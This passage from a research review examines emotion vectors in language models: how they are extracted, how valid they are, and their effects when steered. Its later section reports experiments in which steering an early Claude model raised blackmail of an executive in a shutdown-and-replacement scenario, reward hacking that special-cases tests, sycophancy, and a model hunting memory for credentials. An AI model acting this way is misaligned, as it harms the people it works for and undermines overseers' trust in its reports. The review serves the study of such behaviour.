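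Reddit comments have the advantage that real people wrote and labelled them. But Choi and Weber trained their classifiers only on comments whose emotion the model had named correctly (about 19% of them for Gemma and 14% for Mistral), so the maps describe the cases that were easiest for each model.

Both of these methods can only find emotions that someone has already listed. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks activations down into parts without a list. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives its two steps as

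z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

The first step turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, z. The second uses z to compute an approximation of h, written ĥ. W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d are numbers learned in training, and f and g are simple fixed functions. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but allows only a few entries of z to be active at a time, so each entry tends to represent something specific. Researchers call these entries features and name each one by reading the texts that activate it most. In principle, this method could find a feature for "running out of time" that nobody had thought to include in a list of emotions.

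Researchers often still use emotion words to choose among the features. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, started with 26 emotion categories in English and Chinese. For each category, they used word-association data from people to find up to ten related words, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for "joy", and collected every feature that any of these words activated. In Gemma 2 9B, this gave 986 features for "fear", which they narrowed to 45 key ones. To test the features, they fitted a rule that predicts people's ratings of thousands of words from the features each word activates. A rule fitted to ratings in one language also worked in the other, though less accurately, and valence was easier to predict than arousal.

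The 986 features are probably not all about fear. The English set for all 26 emotions contains 8,249 features, about half of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000. The selection would presumably include a feature that responds to any English adjective. Wu and colleagues accept some redundancy to avoid missing anything. They also show that features in both the English and Chinese sets predict the ratings better than features in neither, so the selection does pick up something relevant.

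A stricter method keeps only the features that affect what the model does. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) selected features by their causal effect on the model's tendency to name the right emotion. An average of 251 features per model, or 3.3 per layer for each emotion, accounted for a substantial part of that effect. They were mostly in the middle and late layers. Another study found 986 features for one emotion at one layer. The contrast suggests that many features are active when a model reads an emotion word but have little influence on its judgement, although the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

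Circuit analysis asks which parts of the network produce an emotion vector. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied six emotions in Llama 3.2 3B. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 480 short descriptions of events and instructed the Llama model to reply to each one in anger, in sadness, in fear and so on, so it had to answer angrily even when the event was a successful product launch. For every event, they subtracted the average activation over the six versions to remove whatever was specific to that event. The resulting vectors represent *expressing* an emotion, which isn't quite the same as understanding someone else's.

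To find the neurons responsible, they calculated

contribution of neuron j = g(j) × (w(j) · v)

where g(j) is how active the neuron is, w(j) is what it adds to the residual stream when active, and v is the emotion vector. A neuron with activation 4 and w · v = 0.5 contributes 2. A neuron with activation 10 contributes nothing if its output is at right angles to v. When the researchers switched off the top two to four neurons in each layer, the emotion score fell sharply, and switching off as many as 128 made little further difference. Attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, showed a similar pattern.

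Some of this fall was inevitable, because the researchers chose the neurons for their contribution to a vector and then measured the effect on that same vector. But they couldn't have known in advance how few neurons it would take. They also found that different emotions mostly use different neurons (the average overlap was about 6%) but share many attention heads (about 45%). The generated text provides independent evidence. When Wang and colleagues boosted the parts they had identified, another language model classified 99.65% of replies as expressing the intended emotion.

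The last method gives up on separate emotions. Sun and colleagues wanted two axes, valence and arousal, that would apply to all of them. They calculated vectors for the 27 GoEmotions categories by subtracting the average activation on neutral comments, and then applied PCA. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component alone had a correlation of up to 0.89 with valence, but no single component did better than 0.54 for arousal. They therefore looked for a mixture of components by choosing the weights β that minimise

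‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

Z contains each emotion's position on the leading components, and y contains the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words. The λ term penalizes large weights. The mixtures reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and the emotions formed a rough circle on the two new axes.

Part of that improvement is automatic, because a mixture of several components nearly always fits 27 points better than one component. The arousal correlation was low on the much larger NRC-VAD word list, which was a harder test. Still, the axes derived from the model's own ratings were similar to those derived from human ratings, so the model's answers about emotion words agree reasonably well with its internal representations.

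Difference of means is probably the best starting point for readable labels. It gives each word its own direction, needs no fitting, and makes it fairly easy to see what went into each vector. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts missing from the word list, and circuit analysis is more useful for explaining where a vector comes from.

### Do other models have the same structure?

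Claude's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't check the original results directly. The closest replication so far is Hollowell's, which kept every setting that Sofroniew and colleagues had disclosed but replaced Claude with the base version of Gemma 2 27B, a model from another company. Gemma's emotion vectors formed families similar to Claude's, and the first component accounted for almost the same share of the variation.

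Gemma's correlations with human valence and arousal ratings were also close to Claude's. They are quite uncertain because they are based on only 45 words. Their 95% intervals (0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal) include Claude's figures, so the two models may not differ.

Hollowell nevertheless did not count arousal as replicated. The arousal axis was clear only from layer 27 of 46 onwards, and only with the full list of 171 words. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation between the second component and arousal dropped to 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found no single component for arousal.

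Hollowell tested how much of this structure the model has to compute by applying the whole procedure to the embeddings of the tokens in the stories and comparing the results with those from layer 31. An embedding is the fixed list of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer, so "bank" has the same embedding in a story about a river as in one about a robbery.

| Measure | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
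|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Much of the structure is therefore already in the stories' vocabulary. Stories about "afraid" and "scared" characters presumably share many words for pounding hearts and dark corridors, and averaging those words is enough to make the two vectors nearly identical. So grouping similar emotions together is weak evidence that a model has understood the stories. The correlation with arousal is better evidence, because most of it appears only after the model has processed the text.

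Gemma also seems to change how it represents emotions in its middle layers. The pattern of similarities among the vectors shifted between layers 22 and 26 and then stayed almost constant until near the final layer. Over the same layers, emotion words began to rank higher on their own vectors' lists of output tokens. The typical word rose from about 23,700th of 256,000 tokens at layer 22 to about 5,400th at layer 23.

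The depth at which this happens varies between models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) ran a smaller version of the procedure on two instruction-tuned models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, with nine stories for each emotion. At each model's best layer, the first component's correlation with valence was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. In Apertus the correlation was close to zero for the first half of the network and then rose steeply, whereas in Gemma it peaked at layer 16 of 42 and then collapsed.

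Those peak figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers could pick the best of 30 or 40 layers. The collapse also shows that copying a setting from one model to another is risky. Sofroniew and colleagues took their readings from Claude about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Anyone who did the same in Gemma 4 E4B with one of the two sets of stories would have found almost no valence axis, and might have concluded that the model lacked one. The similarities between emotions hardly changed at the collapse, so the information was probably still there, but no longer along the first component.

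The choice of stories had an even clearer effect on arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemma and Apertus each write a set of stories, then tested both models on both sets. The arousal correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with Gemma's stories, but never exceeded 0.21 in either model with Apertus's. Gemma's stories may differ more in intensity. If so, a low arousal correlation could reflect stories that vary too little in intensity as much as a gap in the model's knowledge.

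### Emotion vectors from pictures

Models that accept images as well as text can be used to test whether an emotion concept depends on words. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, applied the same procedure to three such models, using Ekman's six emotions. They used three sets of stories, two collections of photographs of real faces, and two sets of generated images, one of portraits and one of emotional scenes. For each image, they averaged activations over all the tokens that represent it.

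The pictures produced recognisable emotion vectors, whose first component generally matched human valence ratings. The match with arousal again depended heavily on the source. But within the same model, a "fear" vector from stories and one from faces pointed in rather different directions, and such pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

Two sets of vectors can have the same internal arrangement even if one is rotated relative to the other. To test for this, Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best aligned the text vectors for five emotions with the image vectors for the same five, then applied it to the sixth. For one collection of faces and both sets of generated images, the similarity of the sixth pair rose to between 0.29 and 0.53, well above what shuffled labels would give. The text vectors could also change how a model interpreted a face, much as the image vectors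 did.

The other collection of faces had much lower similarities, from 0.08 to 0.21, and fewer than half of its comparisons with text beat the threshold for chance. Its vectors placed disgust close to happiness and fear close to anger, which neither the stories nor the other faces did. Changing the source of the stories or pictures affected the arrangement of the emotions more than changing the model did.

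For the same emotion and the same source, the similarity between a vector from Ministral 3 and one from Qwen3-VL was close to zero. This is expected because the two models learned their internal coordinates separately, so the third number in one model's vector has no particular connection with the third number in the other's. To translate between them, Xing and colleagues gave both models the same everyday photographs, with no emotion labels, and worked out how one model's activations map onto the other's. After this translation, the average similarity of matching emotion vectors rose to 0.47. A "fear" vector from one model therefore can't be used in another model until someone has worked out how their coordinates correspond, and even then the match is only partial.

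## Does a label pick out what its name says?

Psychologists hold their measurements to two standards, and a "fear" label should meet both. A reliable measurement gives the same result when repeated, and a valid one measures the thing it's named after. Consistent readings can still be wrong, as when a kitchen scale always shows 200 grams too much.

Reliability is much easier to demonstrate than validity. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model scored documents from 0 to 5 on scales such as "safety concern". The scores from five separate passes agreed almost perfectly, with a coefficient of at least 0.994 out of 1. But prompting a model to check whether a text mentions AI safety doesn't necessarily measure how worried its author is.

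Researchers test validity by looking at how measurements relate to one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) requires that measurements of the same thing correlate (convergent validity), and that they correlate more strongly than measurements of different things (discriminant validity). A "fear" vector from stories should therefore correlate with a "fear" vector from dialogues, and more strongly than with an "anger" vector.

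### Whose emotion, and when?

A label for fear has to specify whose fear it is and when they feel it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors are narrower in scope than their names suggest. The vectors respond to whichever emotion matters for the current phrase or the words about to follow, and don't track how anyone feels over time.

One test used two versions of a message about a couple's anniversary party. The user says the marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the party in identical words. In the early layers, the "happy" scores differ at "hard" and "good", but hardly at all during the description of the party. In later layers, they differ slightly during the description and much more at the colon before Claude's reply, where the model is probably preparing either congratulations or a more careful response.

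The model can also recover an emotion after the text has moved on. In 16 short texts, two people had different emotions and a later sentence mentioned them both again. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" score rose in the later layers, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. A low "calm" score between the two mentions therefore doesn't mean the friend has stopped being calm.

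Layer and position also determine whether a label responds to an emotion or just to its name. When a user denies a positive emotion, the misleadingly high score in the early layers occurs at the emotion word. By the end of the user's statement, those layers distinguish a denial from an affirmation, but at the colon before the reply, only the later layers do. A "happy" label read at the wrong layer or position could therefore count a denial of happiness as happiness.

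To separate the speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. For every emotion, they calculated four vectors, one for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The vector for the human's fear while the human speaks was very similar to the one for the assistant's fear while the assistant speaks. But the vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles, so a high score on one is almost no evidence about the other.

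The same pattern appeared when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2", which suggests that Claude has no special "fear" vector for itself. The vectors from stories were closer to those for the current speaker. A monitor that uses the story vectors could therefore miss a user's fear while the assistant is talking.

Many people would prefer a label for a lasting emotion, such as desperation that an assistant hides behind polite messages for an hour. The researchers tried to find one with the classifier for hidden emotions, which did well in testing and then failed on ordinary documents. They gave each character an emotion in an introduction and varied what the character did with it. These are the results on the 10% of the data that they held back:

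| What the character does | Correct emotion out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

Oddly, the classifier did better when characters hid their emotion or talked about other people than when they expressed it. One explanation is that the model that wrote the dialogues followed recognisable patterns, such as a particular way of making a secretly angry person discuss a colleague. The test dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues, so those patterns would help with both. They wouldn't help with ordinary documents, where even the classifier's highest scores were very low. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't read, or in the stored information that the model uses to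 look back at earlier tokens.

### Would a second attempt find the same vector?

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) calculated vectors for 21 emotions in each of twelve small models, and then the cosine similarity of all 210 pairs of emotions in each model. A rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar two models' orderings of these pairs are, from most alike to least alike. When Jeong used the same procedure for every model, ρ was between 0.74 and 0.92 across five model families.

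Agreement was much lower when Jeong applied different procedures to the same model:

| What changed | ρ in Mistral 7B | ρ in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight details of the procedure | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| The model reads emotional passages or writes its own | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Precision, from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers | 0.215 | 0.527 |

Two different models measured in the same way therefore agreed far better than one model measured in two ways. The eight details were the number of prompts, the number of samples, whether the model chose words at random, the maximum length, the token position, the layer, the chat formatting and the average that was subtracted. Researchers might easily omit most of these when summarizing their method.

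Jeong changed all eight together, in only two models, so we can't tell which mattered most. The paper also describes one extraction as 16-bit in one place and 8-bit in another, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. ρ compares the arrangement of the emotions rather than the individual labels, so two "fear" vectors might both pick out frightening passages even if they belong to very different arrangements.

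It's easy to see how one detail, the average to subtract, could have a large effect. Suppose a model has two numbers per activation. The first measures how emotional a text is and the second how pleasant it is. Neutral texts average (0, 0), happy ones (3, 1) and sad ones (3, −1). If we subtract the neutral average, the cosine similarity of "happy" and "sad" is

(3×3 + 1×(−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

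If we subtract the average of the two emotions, (3, 0), the vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. The vectors for "happy" and "sad" were similar before the subtraction and are now opposite, even though the model hasn't changed.

Something like this may have happened in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, an earlier paper by Jeong that subtracted a neutral average. Opposite emotions did not have a negative similarity in any of the models, and in one model the similarity between "happy" and "sad" was 0.322. Another likely cause, according to Jeong, is that a model's activations tend to point in similar directions whatever the text. Unrelated factual sentences had an average similarity of 0.808 in the same model.

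The effect of precision probably comes from very coarse rounding, such as in 8-bit storage. Hollowell compared 16-bit and 32-bit versions of Gemma 2 27B on a sample of the stories, and even the least similar pair of matching vectors had a similarity of 0.9998.

A repeat test can also overstate how reliable a direction is if it reuses the same prompt wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions that supposedly show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of presenting a task as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around the same task texts. When the pair of wordings stayed the same, directions from two separate halves of the tasks had a similarity of 0.9995. The similarity fell to 0.37 when the wordings differed. Adding wordings made comparisons between models more reliable,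 while adding tasks hardly helped.

That study didn't involve emotions, but it used difference of means, the method behind most emotion vectors. The stories behind Claude's vectors all came from one prompt template, so getting nearly identical vectors from two halves of the stories would be little evidence of what another template would produce. Better evidence is that Sofroniew and colleagues also obtained vectors from the dialogues. On messages that imply an emotion without naming it, the scores from the two sets of vectors shared an average of 66% of their variation.

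For sentiment, which is a simpler distinction than emotion, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, ran a careful repeat test. They used 100 pairs of messages in each of three languages, with one pleased and one annoyed message about the same topic. They chose a layer using ten topics, then repeatedly divided the other fifteen into two groups and calculated a direction from each. No topic appeared in both groups, so shared subject matter couldn't increase the agreement. Across four models, the average cosine similarity of the two directions was:

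| Language | Split-half agreement |
|---|---|
| English | 0.737–0.870 |
| Hausa | 0.589–0.762 |
| Yoruba | 0.101–0.399 |

Native speakers wrote these messages. The Hausa and Yoruba directions also differed from the directions for human translations of the English messages, with a typical similarity of 0.338. This is another reason to test a label in each language on texts that people wrote in that language.

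High agreement did not always mean that a label was valid. In Yoruba, one model's second layer gave an agreement of 0.943, but the direction was almost identical to one that separated long messages from short ones, so it was consistently measuring message length instead of the emotion it was named for.

### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

In one of the Yoruba tests, the two directions had a similarity of only 0.101, yet a probe at the same layer correctly classified the sentiment of 62.5% of new messages, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe can predict a label without identifying a unique direction for it, because several directions may separate the same examples.

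In a hypothetical model, each activation has two numbers. The first responds to danger and the second to long sentences. In one dataset, the frightening texts all have long sentences and the calm ones have short sentences, so their activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1) are both 100% accurate on this dataset, although they're at right angles. They disagree on a calm text with long sentences, which has the activation (−1, 1). The first probe gives it −1 and the second gives it 1, which would count as fear.

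The same thing happens in thousands of dimensions. If w is a probe's direction and h(i) is the activation for example i, then we can add any vector u that is at right angles to every example:

(w + u) · h(i) = w · h(i) + u · h(i) = w · h(i)

The new probe gives every example the same score as before, so it is just as accurate on them. Such a u always exists when there are fewer examples than dimensions, which is common in this research. The fitting method then determines which of the possible directions the probe uses. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that if the classes are separable, logistic regression tends towards the direction with the widest gap between them as its penalty on large weights approaches zero. That direction is a reasonable choice, but it comes from the fitting method and needn't be the one the model uses. Said and colleagues found that,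 in all 23 comparisons, probe weights agreed less between the two groups of topics than differences of means did.

Steering doesn't necessarily identify a unique direction either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that, for small changes, two steering vectors have the same effect if they differ only by a component that later layers ignore. In a Llama model, two methods produced sentiment vectors with a similarity of −0.54, but the resulting outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The outputs could also be similar because neither vector changed them much, which would make this result weaker evidence.

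This matters only if the alternative directions disagree on some text that someone wants to label. They can disagree on a new kind of text, as may have happened with the hidden-emotion classifier, so accuracy on more examples of the same kind is only limited reassurance.

### Emotional, unpleasant or afraid?

A "fear" label might respond to emotional text in general rather than to fear. To distinguish these possibilities, *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used 96 short scenes that convey eight emotions without naming them. In one about grief, a kitchen table is set for two, but one plate is untouched and an urn stands where the other person used to sit. Another 96 scenes covered the same topics without emotion.

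Keeman trained probes on six models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters and measured their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the emotion scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In every model, the probe for telling emotional scenes from neutral ones reached about 1.000 within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. This probe gave 24 equally detailed neutral scenes an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, so it wasn't just detecting vivid writing.

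Identifying *which* emotion a scene conveyed was harder. AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.99, compared with at least 0.999 on texts that contained emotion words, and it dropped most in the smallest models. Probes trained on the scenes also worked better on texts with emotion words than probes trained on those texts worked on the scenes. This supports the decision to ban emotion words from the stories used for Claude's vectors.

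Keeman concludes that models have one mechanism for detecting emotion and another for categorising it. The gap in performance is weak evidence for this, since choosing among eight emotions is harder than giving a yes-or-no answer. Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into the model's processing of scenes with a different emotion. Keeman reports that this succeeded for all 17 pairs, and interprets the result as passing on a general signal that the text is emotional. But the paper defines success as a shift towards the copied emotion, which would suggest that the category was passed on too. Keeman wrote all the scenes alone, and no independent readers confirmed which emotion each one conveys.

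If someone tests a "fear" probe only against neutral text, a general emotion detector could get a perfect score. This is true whether or not there are two mechanisms.

A "fear" label might also respond to anything unpleasant. Khan and colleagues found that removing the main patterns in neutral text improved the average AUROC of their eight emotion vectors from about 0.61 to 0.88 or 0.89. That sounds good, but suppose a "fear" probe can only tell unpleasant text from pleasant text. Of the other seven emotions in the study, four are pleasant and three are unpleasant. The probe would rank fear above the pleasant ones every time and above the unpleasant ones half the time. With equal numbers of texts, its AUROC would be

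(4×1 + 3×0.5) / 7 ≈ 0.79

So most of the improvement over guessing could come from sentiment alone. Together, the vectors accounted for 41% to 67% of the direction that separates positive from negative text, compared with about 1% or less for random directions. To show that a label means fear, researchers need to compare it with anger, sadness and disgust separately.

Closely related words are even harder to tell apart. Hollowell took the twenty highest-scoring passages for each of sixteen fear-related vectors in Gemma 2 27B. The resulting 320 entries contained only 72 different peak tokens, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell describes the whole group as "a single racing-heart detector" on such passages. This overlap is fine for synonyms, but "on edge" and "unnerved" also shared 19 passages, though they differ in meaning.

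The tokens with the highest scores can be misleading too. Just over half of Gemma's vectors peak on tokens without conceptual content, and Hollowell regards this share as a minimum because it doesn't count peaks on ordinary words that are irrelevant to the emotion. Even when one of the top documents contained the emotion word, the peak was on that word in only 9 of 148 cases. Peaks on other tokens may not all be errors, since earlier research found that models summarise sentiment partly at punctuation marks and names.

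On longer passages, each vector's score was between 1.01 and 3.86 standard deviations higher for its own stories than for ordinary text. The differences for "upset" and "hurt" were among the smallest, perhaps because general distress is common in ordinary writing.

However, raw scores for different emotions may not be comparable. Hollowell gave Gemma the twelve messages that Sofroniew and colleagues had used to imply an emotion without naming it. The intended emotion never had the highest raw score. Some vectors scored higher than others on everything, and after Hollowell corrected for this, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 every time. This isn't a fair test of the vectors, because Hollowell made the correction after seeing the failure and measured at the end of the user's message instead of at the colon, but it does show why each label needs its own baseline.

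### Which labels are ready to use?

Before using a "fear" label, researchers should be able to show the following:

| Check | How to run it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| It's repeatable | Fit it again on different topics, with differently worded instructions | Claude's story and dialogue vectors agree fairly well; the Yoruba sentiment directions fail |
| It doesn't need emotion words | Use frightening texts by several writers who avoid them | Claude's vectors and the probes for eight emotions do well on small tests |
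| It isn't something similar | Compare fear with anger, sadness and anxiety, and with non-emotional features such as sentence length | Eight broad emotions are mostly separable; Gemma's "scared" and "frightened" aren't |
| It works on ordinary documents | Read the top passages and compare them with those for random directions | Most story vectors find suitable passages; the lasting-emotion classifier fails |
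| Its scope is clear | Specify the speaker, layer, position and baseline | Claude's story vectors mainly follow the present speaker |

Labels for broad emotions such as fear, anger and joy come closest to picking out the emotions they name. If reported with their scope and baseline, they're good enough to show that a passage involves fear, for example, but not to identify the exact word responsible, distinguish near-synonyms or show how a speaker feels throughout a conversation.

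"Desperate" is less well supported, although it's one of the labels safety researchers most want to use. Its top-scoring passages looked right in Claude, but most of those in Gemma contained no relevant emotion. The label also needs a stricter comparison with urgency. A chef during a busy dinner service is in a hurry but not desperate, while a prisoner years into a life sentence may be desperate without any deadline. If the chef scores higher on this label, "urgent" would be a better name for it.

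## Do the labelled states drive behaviour?

A label can pick out the right passages even if the pattern it describes has no influence on what the model does. If the "desperate" score rises before a model cheats on a coding task, the pattern being scored might be helping to cause the cheating, or a difficult task might be causing both. Researchers investigate this by steering the model.

### What steering can prove

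Researchers usually set the strength of a steering vector relative to the size of the activations. Khan and colleagues use the formula

h′ = h + η‖h‖ (v / ‖v‖)

where h is the activation, v is the vector and η is the strength. Suppose the activation is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the "fear" vector is (3, 4). A strength of 0.05 adds 0.5 units in the direction of "fear", which gives (6.3, 8.4). A negative strength pushes the activation away from "fear".

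If steering changes the model's behaviour, its later layers must respond to the steering, which a probe alone can't show. But a large enough change in any direction might disturb a model, so a good experiment also tries unrelated directions of the same size. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes steering against vectors for test awareness to see how the model behaves when it's less aware of being in a test. As a control, Anthropic used vectors from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

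A vector can also do more than its label suggests. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) paired vectors for rival ethical frameworks and scored each response on both frameworks. In the OLMo and Qwen models, the two vectors in a pair moved both scores the same way or left them unchanged. Someone who measured only the intended framework could have concluded that each vector worked as labelled. An increase in cheating after steering towards "desperate" is stronger evidence for that label if steering towards "angry" or "sad" doesn't have the same effect.

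Results from a single steering strength can also mislead. In one coding session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials. When Anthropic subtracted a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model did this less often and tried ordinary methods instead. Adding enough of the feature also made the searches rarer, because the model refused the task.

Finally, steering can put a model in a state that it wouldn't have reached by itself. *The Pain Axis* (2026) added a "pain" vector to 25 models as they answered prompts with no reference to pain or suffering, and they wrote lines such as "I'm trapped in the drawer". The vector can clearly produce such text, but this doesn't tell us how often the models use it on ordinary prompts. A more direct test is to remove the pattern wherever it occurs:

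h′ = h − (h · u)u

Here u is the emotion vector scaled to length 1. For the activation (2, 1) and the "fear" direction (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2. Removing that component leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of zero. Subtracting a fixed three units along u instead would give a score of −1, which would put the model in an opposite state rather than one without fear.

### Steering Claude's preferences

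Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether emotion vectors affect which activities Claude says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities, presented every pair in both orders (4,032 questions), and converted the answers into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2,465, formatting data 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" score correlated with these ratings at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74.

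They then steered half of the activities by adding a vector to the words that described them. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of preferring an activity with a lead of d points is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so an activity that the model had chosen half the time would win about 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering.

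The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The more closely a vector's score had tracked preferences before steering, the more steering with it changed them (correlation 0.85). This is useful evidence about ordinary use because readings from the unsteered model predicted the effect of steering. But the result doesn't show that each of the 35 labels is right, since vectors that differed only in pleasantness could produce it too.

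It's also unclear how much the steering changed the model's underlying preferences. Steering toward "blissful" on the words "format data into tables" may have much the same effect as rewriting them as "spend a blissful afternoon formatting data". The steering strength was 0.5, at least five times that used in the blackmail and cheating experiments. Stated preferences can also differ from choices. Eleos AI Research, which assessed Mythos Preview for the system card, found that the model's reported preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it would do.

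### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The experiments on misbehaviour are more persuasive because the model had to act. In the blackmail test, an assistant called Alex reads a fictional company's emails. They show that a new AI system will soon replace Alex and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version recognises such tests too well to attempt blackmail.

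The tests for cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, were seven coding tasks that the assistant couldn't solve honestly. In one, a function had to add 100,000 numbers in 0.0001 seconds, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The assistant could pass by checking whether a few of the numbers were evenly spaced and then using a shortcut formula, which would silently give wrong answers for other lists.

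| Test (strength of steering) | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario (0.05) | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating, adding numbers (0.05) | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating, all seven tasks (0.1) | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

These effects are large for a small amount of steering, and they occur in both directions. The drop from 22% to 0% suggests that the unsteered level of "desperate" contributes to the blackmail, although subtracting a fixed amount may have created an opposite state rather than just removing desperation. A separate test without steering compared six versions of the blackmail prompt, with fifty attempts at each. "Desperate" scores tended to be higher on the versions that produced more blackmail, even before the assistant began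 reasoning.

Other emotions provide a partial control. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the results don't depend only on pleasantness. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it. At higher strengths, the assistant emailed the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage, so the measured rate of blackmail fell while the behaviour arguably got worse. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the assistant expressed fewer moral doubts. Desperation is evidently one of several influences, as Sofroniew and colleagues also say.

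The researchers also measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" generally made the assistant more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the assistant politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to check. When steered towards "loving", it encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes instead of fearing their "gift". When steered away from "calm", it swore and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately. The researchers suggest aiming for an emotional balance, and warn that penalising emotional expression in training could teach a model to conceal the underlying states.

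Sun and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards higher arousal increased sycophancy, while steering towards lower arousal reduced it. This is hard to reconcile with the result in Claude, where calm, a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. The difference may arise because calm is also pleasant, or because the two sets of tests measure different kinds of agreement.

Their experiments also suggest a simple explanation for some steering effects. Steering towards lower arousal raised the model's refusal rate on one test set from 20% to 86%, and steering towards higher arousal reduced its refusals of harmful requests in another from 87% to 5%. Steering along nine random directions had little effect. Sun and colleagues point out that refusals depend on a few words, such as "sorry" and "can't", which differ in valence and arousal from words such as "sure". Steering may make those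 words more or less likely, and a reply that begins with "sorry" usually becomes a refusal. This mechanism can't easily explain why Claude wrote a shortcut for evenly spaced numbers, since no single emotional word would commit it to doing so.

### How much does a random push do?

Khan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with random directions in a November 2026 study of two small Qwen models. They measured how the models judge whether a text is positive or negative, a much simpler behaviour than blackmail. They built a valence vector by subtracting the average of four unpleasant emotion vectors from the average of four pleasant ones, with one version made from raw vectors and another from vectors cleaned with neutral text. They compared these with 50 random directions and a direction fitted directly to positive and negative texts.

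The results below show how much steering at the highest strength, 0.05, changed the log odds of the model answering "positive" rather than "negative".

| Direction | 0.5B model, tweets | 3B model, tweets | 0.5B model, film reviews | 3B model, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw valence | 0.112 | 0.276 | 0.101 | 0.342 |
| Cleaned valence | 0.393 | 1.214 | 0.799 | 1.208 |
| Fitted to sentiment | 0.398 | 1.305 | 1.185 | 2.326 |
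| Typical random direction | 0.057 | 0.136 | 0.042 | 0.140 |
| Largest of 50 random directions | 0.187 | 0.590 | 0.219 | 0.473 |

On tweets, the cleaned vector multiplied the larger model's odds of answering "positive" by about 3.4, compared with 1.8 for the strongest random direction and 1.3 for the raw vector. The raw vector did better than a typical random direction every time, but never better than all 50. If Khan and colleagues had tested only the raw vector, they would have seen the expected change and might have credited it to emotion.

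The raw vector probably did badly because most of it had little to do with sentiment. In the smaller model, its cosine similarity with the direction fitted to tweets was 0.08, and cleaning raised it to 0.72. Cleaning made little difference to the main findings in Claude, so it may matter much more in some models than in others.

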